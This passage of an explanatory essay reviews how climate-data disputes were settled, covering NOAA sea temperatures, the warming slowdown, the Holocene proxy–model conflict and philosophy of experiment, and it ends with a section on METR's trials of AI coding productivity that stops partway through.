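Based on the month-by-month differences between records, the new NOAA version's trend did not differ significantly from the buoy or satellite trend, while the other three composites warmed significantly less than both. The float records began in 2005, and two of the three also supported the new version. The third was ambiguous because its trend did not differ significantly from that of any composite.

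Agreement with the buoys is weaker evidence than agreement with the satellites, because NOAA uses the same buoys and gives them extra weight. Hausfather's team therefore called the buoy result a replication and only the satellite result an independent validation. The satellite record was an experimental version that depended partly on buoys, but it closely matched a fully independent satellite record up to 2011. *Satellite-based time-series of sea-surface temperature since 1980 for climate applications* describes a longer record that other researchers can now use to repeat the test over four decades.

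The test also showed why the British record was too cool even though it already included the ship–buoy offset. Ship and buoy readings had warmed at different rates as the types of ship, their speeds and the depths of their hulls changed over two decades, and the British record gave ship readings as much weight as buoy readings. In a summary for general readers, Hausfather and colleagues attributed about half of the difference between the two NOAA versions to the offset, a larger share than in Karl's breakdown. They used a slightly different period and based their estimate on the British record, which lies about halfway between the two versions.

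The British record came with 100 alternative versions, which varied the assumptions behind its corrections to estimate its uncertainty. All of them showed less warming than the buoy data. As with UAH and RSS, the published uncertainty range did not include the error responsible for the discrepancy.

### Whether warming slowed

A better temperature record did not settle whether there had been a slowdown. In *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (2016), Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues praised the corrections to the data but rejected Karl's conclusion. The eleven authors included Michael Mann and Benjamin Santer, neither of whom had a record of playing down global warming. In all three surface records they used, including NOAA's new version, the trend for the fifteen years to 2014 was lower than those for the previous thirty and fifty years.

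Fyfe's team objected mainly to Karl's choice of 1950 to 1999 as the baseline. From the 1950s to the 1970s, sulphate pollution roughly cancelled the warming from greenhouse gases, and global temperature barely rose. A baseline that includes those years has a low warming trend, so later decades can easily match it. The team preferred 1972 to 2001, when human influence grew steadily, and found that the surface warmed significantly more slowly from 2001 to 2014 than in that period.

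They attributed the slowdown mainly to the Pacific, where stronger trade winds had cooled the tropical surface, and partly to volcanic eruptions and a weaker Sun. Of 262 model runs, ten happened to have the Pacific in the same phase as the real one, and those ten reproduced the slow warming. The climate system was still gaining heat during the slowdown. Richard Allan, who studies the Earth's energy balance, told NASA (2015) that in some decades more heat reaches deeper water, so the surface can warm more slowly while the ocean gains heat faster.

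But natural fluctuations had sped up the warming during Fyfe's baseline period, 1972 to 2001, as his team acknowledged. Karl had compared the early 2000s with a half-century that included a slow period, while Fyfe's team compared them with three unusually fast decades. Warming was slower than in the decades just before, as Fyfe's team said, but this is not evidence that the warming caused by greenhouse gases had weakened, and they did not claim it was.

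Their explanation implied that warming would speed up when the Pacific changed phase, and they cited forecasts of such a change. The record heat of 2015 came before their paper was in print. Estimates published in June 2026 put human-caused warming at 0.27 °C per decade for 2016 to 2025 (range 0.2 to 0.4), more than twice the rate Karl's team had found for the start of the century. This faster warming supports the view that the slowdown was temporary, but it does not show how much of the change came from the Pacific, because weaker aerosol cooling also contributed.

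## Holocene temperatures: a conflict between proxies and models that is still open

The Holocene is the warm period that began when the last ice age ended about 12,000 years ago. For most of it, nobody can check temperature estimates against instruments, as Hausfather's team did when it compared NOAA's sea temperatures with data from buoys, satellites and floats. Averages of proxies show the world cooling over the 5,000 or 6,000 years before industrialization, while climate models show it warming slightly. In 2014 the climate scientist Zhengyu Liu and his colleagues called this mismatch the Holocene temperature conundrum. Several teams have since proposed solutions, some of which contradict each other.

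### Why the proxies and the models disagree

Marcott, Shakun and colleagues (2013), in *A Reconstruction of Regional and Global Temperature for the Past 11,300 Years*, averaged 73 proxy temperature records, about 80% of them from the sea. The average rose by about 0.6 °C between 11,300 and 9,500 years ago, stayed level until 5,500 years ago, and then fell by 0.7 °C by the nineteenth century. Most of the cooling came from sites north of 30° N, especially around the North Atlantic, where temperatures fell by about 2 °C. Tropical temperatures hardly changed after 5,000 years ago.

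Marcott's team attributed the cooling to slow changes in the Earth's orbit. About 10,000 years ago the Earth was closest to the Sun in the northern summer, whereas now it is closest in early January, so northern summers have received less sunlight over time. Weaker summers let more snow and ice survive, which reflect sunlight that darker ground would absorb. The tilt of the Earth's axis has also decreased, which reduces yearly sunlight near the poles and increases it in the tropics. The team knew that greenhouse gases had risen by about 0.5 watts per square metre in the same period, enough for roughly 0.4 °C of warming. They thought the orbital changes might have offset this warming, because their effect on sunlight in any one place and season is much larger than the greenhouse effect.

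Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *The Holocene temperature conundrum*, answered that the orbital changes cancel out when averaged over the globe and the year. The remaining influences, shrinking ice sheets in the early Holocene and rising greenhouse gases later, both cause warming. Three climate models, run with realistic histories of these influences, each warmed by about 0.5 °C over the Holocene, which left a gap of about 1 °C between models and proxies.

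They also ran the models with one influence at a time. Ice sheets alone produced about 0.3 °C of warming, and so did greenhouse gases alone, but orbital changes alone had a small effect with no consistent sign. In a larger comparison, 29 models simulated the climate of 6,000 years ago with only the orbit changed. Eighteen simulated warming since then and eleven simulated cooling. In a newer set of fifteen models, which also included the lower greenhouse gas levels of the time, all simulated warming, so the models now disagree more with the proxies.

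Liu's simulations left out volcanic eruptions, but these are unlikely to explain the cooling. Marcott's curve had fallen by more than 0.5 °C by about the year 1000, when volcanic activity was weak. Even if the early Holocene had had no eruptions, the models could not have produced that much cooling.

The conflict affects how recent temperatures rank within the Holocene. According to Marcott's team, the decade 2000–2009 was warmer than about three quarters of the Holocene but did not exceed its peak temperature. If the models are right, recent temperatures are higher than any earlier in the Holocene.

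### Did the proxies record summer?

Most of the ocean evidence comes from two proxies. One is alkenones, molecules that certain algae make with a structure that varies with water temperature. The other is the ratio of magnesium to calcium in the shells of tiny floating organisms, which rises with temperature. Researchers usually treat both as records of the annual average. But if the organisms grow mainly in summer, their remains record summer temperatures, and northern summers should have cooled as they received less sunlight.

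Liu and his colleagues tested this idea by sampling their models as if the northern ocean proxies recorded only summer. This turned the models' warming into a cooling of 0.25 °C, half as much as in Marcott's curve. But the simulated cooling began 10,000 years ago, with no warm plateau, and the simulated trends across the 73 sites had essentially no correlation with the measured ones. The team also found that removing the five ocean records with the strongest cooling, all from alkenones, eliminated the net cooling between the early and late Holocene. To eliminate the cooling since the middle Holocene, they had to remove about half of the cooling sites, so that part of the curve is more robust.

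Bova, Rosenthal and colleagues (2021), in *Seasonal origin of the thermal maxima at the Holocene*, went further and tried to convert seasonal records into annual ones. Liu was a co-author. They calibrated their method on the last interglacial, the previous warm period, from 128,000 to 115,000 years ago. Seasonal sunlight varied much more then than in the Holocene, while greenhouse gases and ice sheets were fairly steady. For each ocean record they:

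- found the 30-day period of the year whose changing sunlight best matched the record;
- calculated how many degrees the record changed for each watt per square metre of difference between that period's sunlight and the annual average;
- used that figure to subtract the seasonal part from the Holocene record.

The temperature record from a core off Papua New Guinea, for example, matched August sunlight, with a sensitivity of 0.021 °C per watt. If August sunlight fell by an illustrative 20 watts relative to the annual average, the method would attribute 0.42 °C of cooling to the season and remove it. Across 44 sites between 40° S and 40° N, the method turned the cooling into a warming of 0.25 ± 0.21 °C over about 6,500 years.

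The method has some independent support. In most studies that trap sinking particles, more of these shells and alkenones fall in the northern summer and autumn. The two proxies also give opposite Holocene trends in neighbouring cores from the eastern equatorial Pacific, so they cannot both record the annual average.

### Objections to the seasonal correction

Marcott and Jeremy Shakun, his co-author in 2013, wrote the main criticism with two colleagues, so both sides were defending earlier work. Laepple, Shakun and colleagues (2022), in *Concerns of assuming linearity in the reconstruction of thermal maxima*, argued that the method would also remove a real annual cooling. If the Papua New Guinea record did measure the annual average, and that average fell by 0.42 °C because summer sunlight controlled it, the record would look exactly like one from an organism that grew only in August. The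 method would again remove all the cooling.

They tested the method on the same model simulation that Bova's team had used, where the true annual temperature is known. When they gave it true annual averages, it wrongly found a seasonal bias in 79% of the ocean. They then added artificial trends and warm peaks to the last interglacial, equally in every month, and the method returned a nearly flat annual temperature each time. They also gave it temperatures from a single month, as a seasonally biased proxy would, and repeated this for all twelve months. At 34 of Bova's 44 sites, the correction improved the record for fewer than six of the months.

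Bova and her colleagues replied that the method could not be expected to work for some of the months in the last test, and that most of their records pointed to July, August or September. They accepted that the method needed a threshold to prevent false detections, but said the resulting errors were at most a few tenths of a degree. That is small compared with the temperature swings of the last interglacial but similar in size to a Holocene warming of 0.25 °C, though the Holocene errors should be smaller because seasonal sunlight changed less. They also said the artificial trends broke the method's basic assumption, which is that sunlight controlled ocean temperatures in the last interglacial. The trends do break it, but the dispute is about whether that assumption is correct, and the proxy records alone cannot show whether it is.

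Sea ice is one reason to doubt it. Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Non-trivial role of internal climate feedback on interglacial temperature evolution*, pointed out that polar sea ice expanded during the last interglacial. They inferred from a model experiment on sea-ice loss that this expansion could have cooled the tropical ocean by an annual average of at least 0.6 °C. Bova's team answered that sea ice probably varied in step with summer sunlight, and so changed the size of the temperature response but not its timing. This reply seems to strengthen Laepple's objection, since the method wrongly treats an annual cooling in step with summer sunlight as a seasonal bias.

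The correction also stops at 40° N, while Laepple's team put the largest mismatch between proxies and models further north. Bova and her colleagues blamed the northern cooling mainly on a few records near ocean fronts, where currents can change the temperature regardless of sunlight. *Global temperature modes shed light on the Holocene temperature conundrum* (2020) partly supports them. It reports that the cooling in Marcott's average disappears without the North Atlantic marine records. It also reports that fossil pollen from North America and Europe indicates warming until about 3000 BCE and no large trend for the next 3,000 years.

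### Combining proxies with models

Data assimilation, a technique from weather forecasting, combines proxies and models. Researchers start with a model's estimate of past temperature and adjust it towards the proxies, giving less weight to more uncertain evidence. They also use the model to estimate how temperatures in different places are related, so they can use a record from one site to adjust the estimate for regions that have none.

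Osman, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Globally resolved surface temperatures since the Last Glacial Maximum*, found a steady global warming of about 0.5 °C over the past 9,000 years. Bova and her colleagues cited this as support from a completely different method. But another assimilation, *Reconstructing Holocene temperatures in time and space using paleoclimate data assimilation*, produced a temperature peak about 6,400 years ago, followed by slow cooling. A test in that study showed that an overlooked summer bias could explain some of the warmth, but not enough to account for the difference from the models.

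A made-up example shows how two such studies can disagree. Suppose the model has a region 0.1 °C cooler 6,000 years ago than in the nineteenth century, with an uncertainty of 0.3 °C, and a proxy has it 0.6 °C warmer, with an uncertainty of 0.6 °C. The proxy's weight is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.2

and the combined estimate is −0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.04 °C warmer, which is almost no change. If the researchers think the proxy is as accurate as the model, its weight rises to 0.5 and the region becomes 0.25 °C warmer. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The answer depends on how far the researchers trust each side, which is what they disagree about. A proxy with an unrecognised summer bias would also distort the result, since the technique can correct only for biases that researchers have described to it.

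| Study | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marcott and colleagues | 73 proxy records | 0.7 °C of cooling since 5,500 years ago |
| Liu and colleagues | Three climate models | About 0.5 °C of warming over the Holocene |
| Bova and colleagues | Ocean proxies, 40° S to 40° N, corrected for season | 0.25 °C of warming since 6,500 years ago |
| Osman and colleagues | Data assimilation | About 0.5 °C of warming since 9,000 years ago |
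| *Reconstructing Holocene temperatures in time and space using paleoclimate data assimilation* | Data assimilation | Peak about 6,400 years ago, then slow cooling |

### Missing vegetation and dust

The error may instead be in the models. In the early and middle Holocene, stronger summer monsoons brought rain to North Africa and plants spread across the Sahara, while in north-western Canada forest replaced tundra. Lake levels and pollen show these changes without a proxy having to be converted into a temperature. Plants are darker than sand or snow and absorb more sunlight, so a model with too little vegetation in the Sahara and the Arctic will make the middle Holocene too cold.

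Some researchers have simulated a warm peak in the middle Holocene, closer to the proxies, by adding vegetation to the Sahara, the northern mid-latitudes and the Arctic in their models. But they set the vegetation themselves instead of letting the models calculate it. Two of the three models Liu's team used in 2014 did calculate their own vegetation, and they still simulated warming throughout the Holocene. Either those models simulate too little plant growth in response to a stronger monsoon, or vegetation has less effect on temperature than the newer experiments suggest.

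A greener Sahara also releases less dust. *A Possible Role of Dust in Resolving the Holocene Temperature Conundrum* (2018) estimated that this could have made the middle Holocene up to 0.3 °C warmer. As the monsoon weakened and the desert returned, the dust would have cooled the world. The effect covers less than a third of the 1 °C gap, and the paper proposed it together with a summer bias in the proxies. Liu's summer test had closed about three quarters of the gap, from a warming of 0.5 °C to a cooling of 0.25 °C. As a rough sum, adding the largest estimate for dust would close the rest.

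### The 2023 review

In 2023 Darrell Kaufman and Ellie Broadman reviewed the debate in *Nature*. Kaufman, of Northern Arizona University (NAU), had led a larger proxy compilation that also showed cooling, and had contributed to the IPCC's latest report. According to NAU's *Before global warming, was the Earth cooling down or heating up?*, the review concluded that the world was probably warmer 6,500 years ago than in the late nineteenth century, and then cooled until the 1800s. It estimated that the change was probably less than 1 °C, smaller than the warming of the past hundred years. Kaufman and Broadman wrote for ScienceAlert that there is strong evidence for less Arctic sea ice and more vegetation about 6,000 years ago, both of which would have darkened the Earth's surface.

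If they are right, models underestimate feedbacks that can amplify warming, which would be a reason to expect more warming in future. Kaufman and Broadman did not claim to have settled the matter and thought recent claims to have settled it were premature. Other researchers disputed their preferred answer in 2024, arguing that most of the proxies reflect warm-season temperatures in the middle and northern latitudes.

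### The missing winter record

Reliable winter temperature records would be the best test of whether the apparent cooling is a summer bias. Northern winters gained sunlight during the Holocene while summers lost it, so if the seasonal explanation is right, the records should show that northern winters warmed. Evidence that winters also cooled would seriously weaken that explanation.

The existing winter records conflict. *The Holocene temperature conundrum answered by mollusk records from East Asia* cites winter reconstructions from several high-latitude parts of Eurasia that seem to support the models' long warming. *Spatial patterns of Holocene temperature changes over mid-latitude Eurasia* cites reconstructions from East Asia and the Northern Hemisphere in which both summer and winter were warmest in the early to middle Holocene.

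Better winter records are hard to get because few proxies can separate one season from another. Many of the organisms that leave proxies grow mainly in the warm months, and pollen records can reflect rainfall as well as temperature. In the tropical ocean, summer and annual temperatures are so closely related today that a proxy correlates about equally well with both, so Bova's team had to use the last interglacial to calibrate their method. The temperature change is also small. A change of 0.5 °C over 6,000 years is less than 0.01 °C per century, and Marcott's team assumed an uncertainty of 1 °C for a single proxy when they tested their method on artificial data. Averaging would not remove a summer bias that many records shared. Only 11 of the team's 73 records came from south of 30° S.

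Researchers understand the physical cause of seasonal bias in at least one proxy, borehole temperatures. These preserve traces of past surface temperature, but snow insulates the ground from cold winter air, so the record leans towards summer by an amount that researchers can calculate. Bova and her colleagues hope to understand the marine proxies in a similar way, which would make their statistical correction unnecessary. Kaufman's laboratory is testing another approach that estimates past temperature from chemical reactions in amino acids preserved in lake mud.

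## What settled the climate disputes, and what did not

Scientists have argued about Holocene temperatures for more than a decade without agreement, but they took only five months to find the fault behind the false cooling of the upper ocean. In the table, time to resolution runs from the publication of the disputed result until someone found the fault or, where no single fault explained the conflict, until later evidence answered the question.

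| What disagreed | Cause | Who found it | Deciding evidence | Time to resolution | Who conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAH satellite record and thermometers, 1979–1995 | Falling satellites, for two thirds of the gap | Wentz and Schabel, outsiders | Geometry and tracking data | 8 years | UAH, on this fault only |
| UAH and RSS, lower troposphere | Drift correction with the wrong sign | Mears and Wentz, rivals | A second calculation from raw data | 7 years | UAH |
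| UAH and RSS, middle troposphere | Largely one coefficient for NOAA-9 | Mears and colleagues | None | Open since 2003 | No one |
| Surface and tropospheric warming, globally | Several faults, and error ranges that were too narrow | Rival groups | New satellite and balloon records | 16 years | Both sides signed the 2006 assessment |
| Models and measurements, tropical troposphere | Disputed | – | None | Open since 2004 | Most accept a gap but not its cause |
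| Hockey stick, centring | Wrong baseline average | McIntyre and McKitrick, outsiders | Random-number test that others repeated | Nearly 7 years | Both 2006 reviews; Mann denied that it mattered |
| Hockey stick, recent warmth against the past | Few early proxies | Mann's team admitted it in 1999 | More proxies, several methods | About 20 years | Not the original critics |
| Upper-ocean cooling and rising sea level | Faulty floats, falling probes | Willis, an author of the result | Satellite sea levels | 5 months | The authors |
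| NOAA's old and new sea temperatures | Change from ships to buoys, uncorrected ship readings | Karl's team at NOAA | Records from one type of instrument | Under 2 years | Fyfe's team praised the new data |
| Whether warming slowed after 1998 | Different baselines | Fyfe's team | None | Open since 2015 | No one |
| Holocene proxies and models | Disputed | – | None | Open since 2014 | No one |

Researchers changed particular numbers much more readily than their overall position. UAH accepted that the satellites it used were losing altitude and revised its published trend, but it did not accept its critics' view of how much the air had warmed. Christy signed the 2006 assessment, which found no global discrepancy. Four years later, Christy et al. (2010) calculated that the tropical lower troposphere had warmed only 0.8 (±0.3) times as fast as the surface, compared with about 1.4 times in climate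 models.

These disputes are famous, so they probably lasted longer than most. Many instrument faults never become public arguments.

### The procedures that did the work

For data to settle a dispute, both sides need to estimate the same quantity. UAH and RSS each published a trend for the same layer of air, so Mears and his colleagues could trace more than half of the difference to one coefficient. In the argument about the slowdown in warming, Karl's team and Fyfe's team estimated different quantities because they compared the early 2000s with different earlier periods. More data on recent temperatures cannot settle which baseline is right.

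Rivals also need the raw data, and in 2000 a National Research Council panel wanted the raw data for the satellite record released. In a chapter of Lloyd and Winsberg's *Climate Modelling* (2018), Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of science at Indiana University, considers this approach crucial to the eventual solution.

A second group that processes the raw data independently can find mistakes the first group missed, such as UAH's sign error, but the groups may still disagree. Thorne and colleagues compared the published trends for the middle troposphere as the record lengthened. After 1997, when several satellite analyses became available, the trends differed considerably and showed little sign of converging. The extra analyses gave a better idea of how uncertain the trend was.

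Agreement is stronger evidence when the instruments use different physics. The philosopher Ian Hacking explained why with an example from biology, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). Ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes all show the same pattern of dots in cells. They have different faults, so it would be a strange coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. In climate science, satellite measurements of sea level exposed the faulty ocean floats, and balloon winds provided a check on balloon thermometers. Thorne and his colleagues point out that weather services changed their wind measurements less often than their temperature measurements, and that faults in wind data are usually easier to spot.

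Hacking's argument fails if the instruments happen to have similar errors. Balloons and satellites measure temperature in very different ways, but their records agreed in the 1990s partly because both showed too little warming.

Physical laws that nobody questioned helped to settle two of the disputes. UAH could not dispute the geometry of a falling satellite, and Willis could not deny that water expands as it warms. A law is less useful when people disagree about whether it applies, as they do about tropical convection on timescales of decades.

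A longer record reduces noise, but few people guessed correctly how long this would take. According to Thorne and his colleagues, one researcher predicted in 1982 that the expected greenhouse trends would be detectable in balloon data within ten years, and another later thought it would take 20 to 35 more years. A longer record does not remove a bias, and it can make a conflict worse, as it did in the tropics, where the extra years made the gap between models and measurements statistically significant.

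UAH and RSS have estimated the same quantity from the same raw data for over twenty years, and they still disagree even as the record has grown. No outside measurement shows how to correct for a satellite's drift. Holocene temperature reconstructions have a similar problem, because there are no instrument readings from 4000 BCE to check the proxies against.

### Panels, hearings and courts

No expert panel discovered the fault behind any of these conflicts. Panels could also repeat a common mistake. In 1995 the IPCC treated the remaining biases in the satellite data as minimal, three years before Wentz and Schabel showed that the satellites were losing altitude, which biased their readings.

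Panels did make the disagreement clearer. The North committee graded its confidence century by century, which neither Mann nor his critics had done. The 2000 panel on the satellite discrepancy, which included Christy and his critics, reached conclusions that were awkward for both sides. It said the surface warming was real, so nobody could reasonably cite Christy against the thermometer record after that. It also said, as Lloyd notes, that climate models were not yet reliable enough to show whether the surface and tropospheric trends were physically consistent.

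In *A Vast Machine* (2010), the historian Paul Edwards describes the IPCC's method as bringing "controversy within consensus", meaning that its reports cover the full range of expert opinion. This works only if people who disagree take part. The 2025 Department of Energy report had five authors who broadly agreed with one another, and none of them corrected its claim that the stratosphere had warmed.

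Congressional hearings tended to simplify the science. According to Skeptical Science, Senator Ted Cruz used a real mismatch between models and satellite data to argue that the planet was not warming and that humans did not affect the climate. The mismatch supports neither conclusion. The 2006 hearings on the hockey stick were more useful, because North said under questioning that he did not dispute Wegman's criticism of the method. Political pressure also had one good indirect effect, since Barton's letters to Mann and his co-authors led Boehlert to request the North committee's study.

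No hearing, subpoena or lawsuit in these disputes changed an estimate of temperature. Lamar Smith's subpoena produced 301 pages of documents, which contained no information about sea temperatures. The jury in Mann's defamation case had to decide what two writers had done to his reputation, which did not require deciding how warm the fifteenth century was. Courts are better at establishing how people behaved. The lawsuit over the Department of Energy report, for example, made the group's emails public, which showed how officials had described its task.

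### The experimenters' regress

Scientists normally test a new instrument by checking that it gives the right result. If they disagree about what the right result is, they need a good instrument to find out, but they can recognise a good instrument only by its results. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, calls this circle the experimenters' regress.

Collins developed the idea while studying the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from violent cosmic events. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), Collins explains why the six failures could not settle the matter by themselves. Experiments depend on skills nobody can fully write down, so a failed replication might mean that there were no waves or that the replication was poor. He argues that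 scientists rejected Weber's claims partly because some of them worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

The satellite dispute involved similar circular reasoning. UAH cited balloon data as evidence that its record was sound, but some stations in one balloon record had been corrected using UAH's data.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes about the history and philosophy of experiments, replies that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article lists them:

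- Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results.
- They analysed their own data with Weber's preferred method, in case their method was missing the signal, and still found nothing.
- They put pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them again in the output. Weber's method of analysis could not find such pulses.
- Weber admitted a programming error that had produced false matches between his two detectors. He had also reported matches between recordings made four hours apart.

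Franklin accepts that no formal rule says how many mistakes discredit an experiment. He thinks the physicists nevertheless made a reasoned judgement.

Collins replies that an artificial pulse is not a gravitational wave. The test assumes that a detector responds to both in the same way, and Weber could have denied this. A summary of the case on a Cardiff University website says that he could have defended his claims for longer by rejecting the calibration. In the encyclopedia's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin objects that the search for gravitational waves was not at all typical of physics. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) argues that experimental evidence alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but that physicists had good reasons to find one side more credible.

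Collins once thought he was showing that the physical world was a social construct, but by 1981 he had decided that nobody could prove this. He now claims only that data cannot settle a dispute in the short term while some scientists are prepared to argue with the interpretation. When detectors recorded a gravitational wave in September 2015, he first assumed it was a false alarm. Three days later he was convinced it was real and had started writing a book about it.

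Several of the climate disputes included tests like the artificial pulses. McIntyre and McKitrick used random series, von Storch and Zorita used a simulated climate, and Laepple's team used annual temperatures with no seasonal bias. Franklin's reply fits the first two cases well, because people with no stake in the result could repeat the test and accept it.

The Holocene case went more as Collins would expect. Bova's team rejected the tests with artificial trends because the trends broke the method's main assumption. Weber could have rejected the pulses on the same grounds. The objection may be right, but it means the test cannot end the dispute until someone checks the assumption separately.

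### How much theory is in the data

Lloyd draws a different lesson from the satellite case. She distinguishes "direct" empiricists, who treat measurements as a plain reflection of the world, from "complex" empiricists, who think every dataset also contains theory and human choices. On her account, Christy and Spencer were direct empiricists about the balloon data, and they blamed the models when the models did not match it.

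Their opponents pointed out that calculating a global trend from balloon thermometer readings requires many decisions. Balloon stations are few and unevenly spread, so when some open or close, the calculated global average can change even if the temperature has not. Lloyd cites a 1999 study by Santer, Wigley and others of two versions of a British balloon dataset. Both versions came from the same raw readings, but they had markedly different trends for 1979 to 1996, mainly because they covered different parts of the globe. Changing the assumption about how large an area each station represents could turn a warming trend into a cooling one.

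Lloyd uses the case to criticise a common account of testing, in which scientists count a model as wrong if measurements contradict its predictions. She concludes that the models were mostly right and the early data mostly wrong.

This conclusion is sound when applied to the original claim that the troposphere had not warmed. It is less secure for the tropics, where most researchers now think the models show too much warming. Her division also seems a little unfair to Christy, who spent years correcting his own satellite data and knew how much judgement this took. A larger problem is that anyone can save a failed model by saying that data contain theory. The critics of the satellite record had a better argument because they found specific faults and supported these findings with evidence that did not come from climate models, such as tracking data.

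Edwards goes further than Lloyd and writes that "without models, there are no data". He is referring both to the large simulations that project future climate and to what he calls data models, the calculations a global temperature record depends on to fill gaps between stations and adjust for changes of instrument. Reanalyses fall between the two. The simulations in turn contain many measured quantities. Edwards therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat a dispute about climate as a contest between models and data.

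He says the historical record shimmers, because each re-examination changes it slightly. The versions have still converged on about 0.75 °C of warming between 1900 and the time he was writing. He thinks it is possible, but extremely unlikely, that a version showing no warming will ever appear.

If Edwards is right, a comparison between a climate model and measurements can be circular, depending on which model was used to process the measurements. Correcting a ship's reading for the heat of its engine room involves no assumption about greenhouse gases. RSS used a climate model to estimate the daily temperature cycle, but using UAH's estimate instead hardly changed its global trend. Other cases are less clear. A team in Vienna found jumps in balloon records by comparing them with a reanalysis, which already combined many other observations with a model. The team's results are therefore not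 fully independent of those observations. The Holocene assimilations cannot independently test models, because a model supplies a large part of their results.

### Does scrutiny favour the expected answer?

Lloyd's conclusion that the models were right and the data wrong raises a suspicion of bias. Scientists look harder for faults in surprising results than in expected ones, so their corrections could move the measurements towards the accepted view even if every correction is valid.

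Suppose the true trend is 0.10 °C per decade and theory predicts 0.20. A record contains two faults that each lower its trend by 0.05 and two that each raise it by 0.05, so it shows the true value. Because 0.10 looks too low, researchers search for faults that would lower the trend. They find and correct both, which gives 0.20, and they stop because this agrees with the theory. Both corrections are right, but the record is now 0.10 too high.

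Something similar happened in physics when Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the gyromagnetic ratio, which relates an electron's magnetism to its rotation. They stopped looking for errors when they got 1, the value their theory predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and agreed on a different value.

Climate scientists acknowledge that discrepancies force them to re-examine both the models and the data, as RealClimate's *Et Tu LT?* explained in 2005. That post reported that three new papers had mostly resolved the satellite dispute "in favour of the models". Thorne and colleagues found that, at most heights, newer balloon datasets showed more tropical warming than the two that the IPCC had used in 2007. With the newest datasets, the apparent conflict with the models disappeared.

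But several corrections went the other way:

| Correction | Who made it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument heating and drift, 2000 | UAH | Lowered the satellite trend by about 0.07 °C per decade |
| Full centring in the hockey stick | Wahl and Ammann, after McIntyre and McKitrick | Made the fifteenth century about 0.05 °C warmer |
| All corrections to the surface record since 1880, taken together | NOAA | Lowered the warming trend from 0.085 °C per decade in the uncorrected data to 0.068 |
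| Version 5 of the satellite record | STAR | Lowered the tropospheric trend from 0.23 to 0.14 °C per decade |

The last two are the better evidence, because neither NOAA nor STAR had a reputation for doubting global warming. UAH's correction is also useful because Christy and Spencer had an incentive to look for faults that had raised the trend, while their critics looked for faults that had lowered it. In the invented example, a second team with the opposite expectation would have found the other two faults and brought the trend back to 0.10. McIntyre did similar work on temperature reconstructions, and Edwards notes that mainstream scientists check such outside audits and adopt their most significant findings.

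The satellite records are also evidence against a strong drift towards the consensus. If researchers had kept correcting their data until it matched the models, the records should have converged on the models' trend. But UAH and STAR still show much less warming than RSS, and all three tend to show less than the models.

Researchers can also reduce the problem by automating their corrections. Researchers working on one British balloon record tested their automated method against simulated errors and concluded that the record quite likely showed too little warming since 1979. A program applies the same rules whichever answer people expect, although its programmers may have chosen the rules with an answer in mind.

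Gravitational-wave researchers went further, according to Collins. A few people secretly added false signals to the data, so the others had to analyse signals without knowing whether they were real. He found that the analysts still had to rely on assumptions that no calculation could prove, but they could not adjust their scrutiny to a known answer. None of the climate disputes in the table included a blind test like this.

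NOAA's 2015 revision came out during an argument about why warming had apparently slowed, and Karl's team may well have looked harder at their sea temperatures because the trend seemed too low. But Hausfather's team later got a similar trend from buoys alone and from satellites alone, and the satellite result did not depend on NOAA's reasons for looking. Selective checking is a much stronger objection to the tropical balloon records, because there are few independent measurements to compare them with.

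## Conflicting evidence about what AI systems can do

Several groups have tried to measure how much AI speeds up software development and research, and the answer is disputed. Programmers generally believe it makes them much faster. Controlled trials have found both gains and losses, company records show much more code but few more finished products, and AI companies report large gains from data that outsiders cannot check. Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) have risen very fast.

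### The 2025 trial

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, ran the trial that started much of the argument. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on the same large public software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on that task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and early-2025 versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

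The researchers fixed the list of tasks before the random draw because AI can increase the amount of code without increasing the amount of useful work. With AI, the programmers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast. A study that counted lines would have reported a large gain. METR measured the time to finish each task instead:

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

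| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers were slower with AI but still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't poor judges of their work apart from the effect of AI.

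The measured slowdown also depended on how it was calculated. The simple ratio of average times gave 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be a little harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and his colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including that the programmers knew their projects well and that the projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. They warned that AI might well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

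Earlier trials found gains in other settings. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, though with a wide error range. The two trials estimated different quantities, so both could be right.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR started a second trial in August 2025, using newer AI tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

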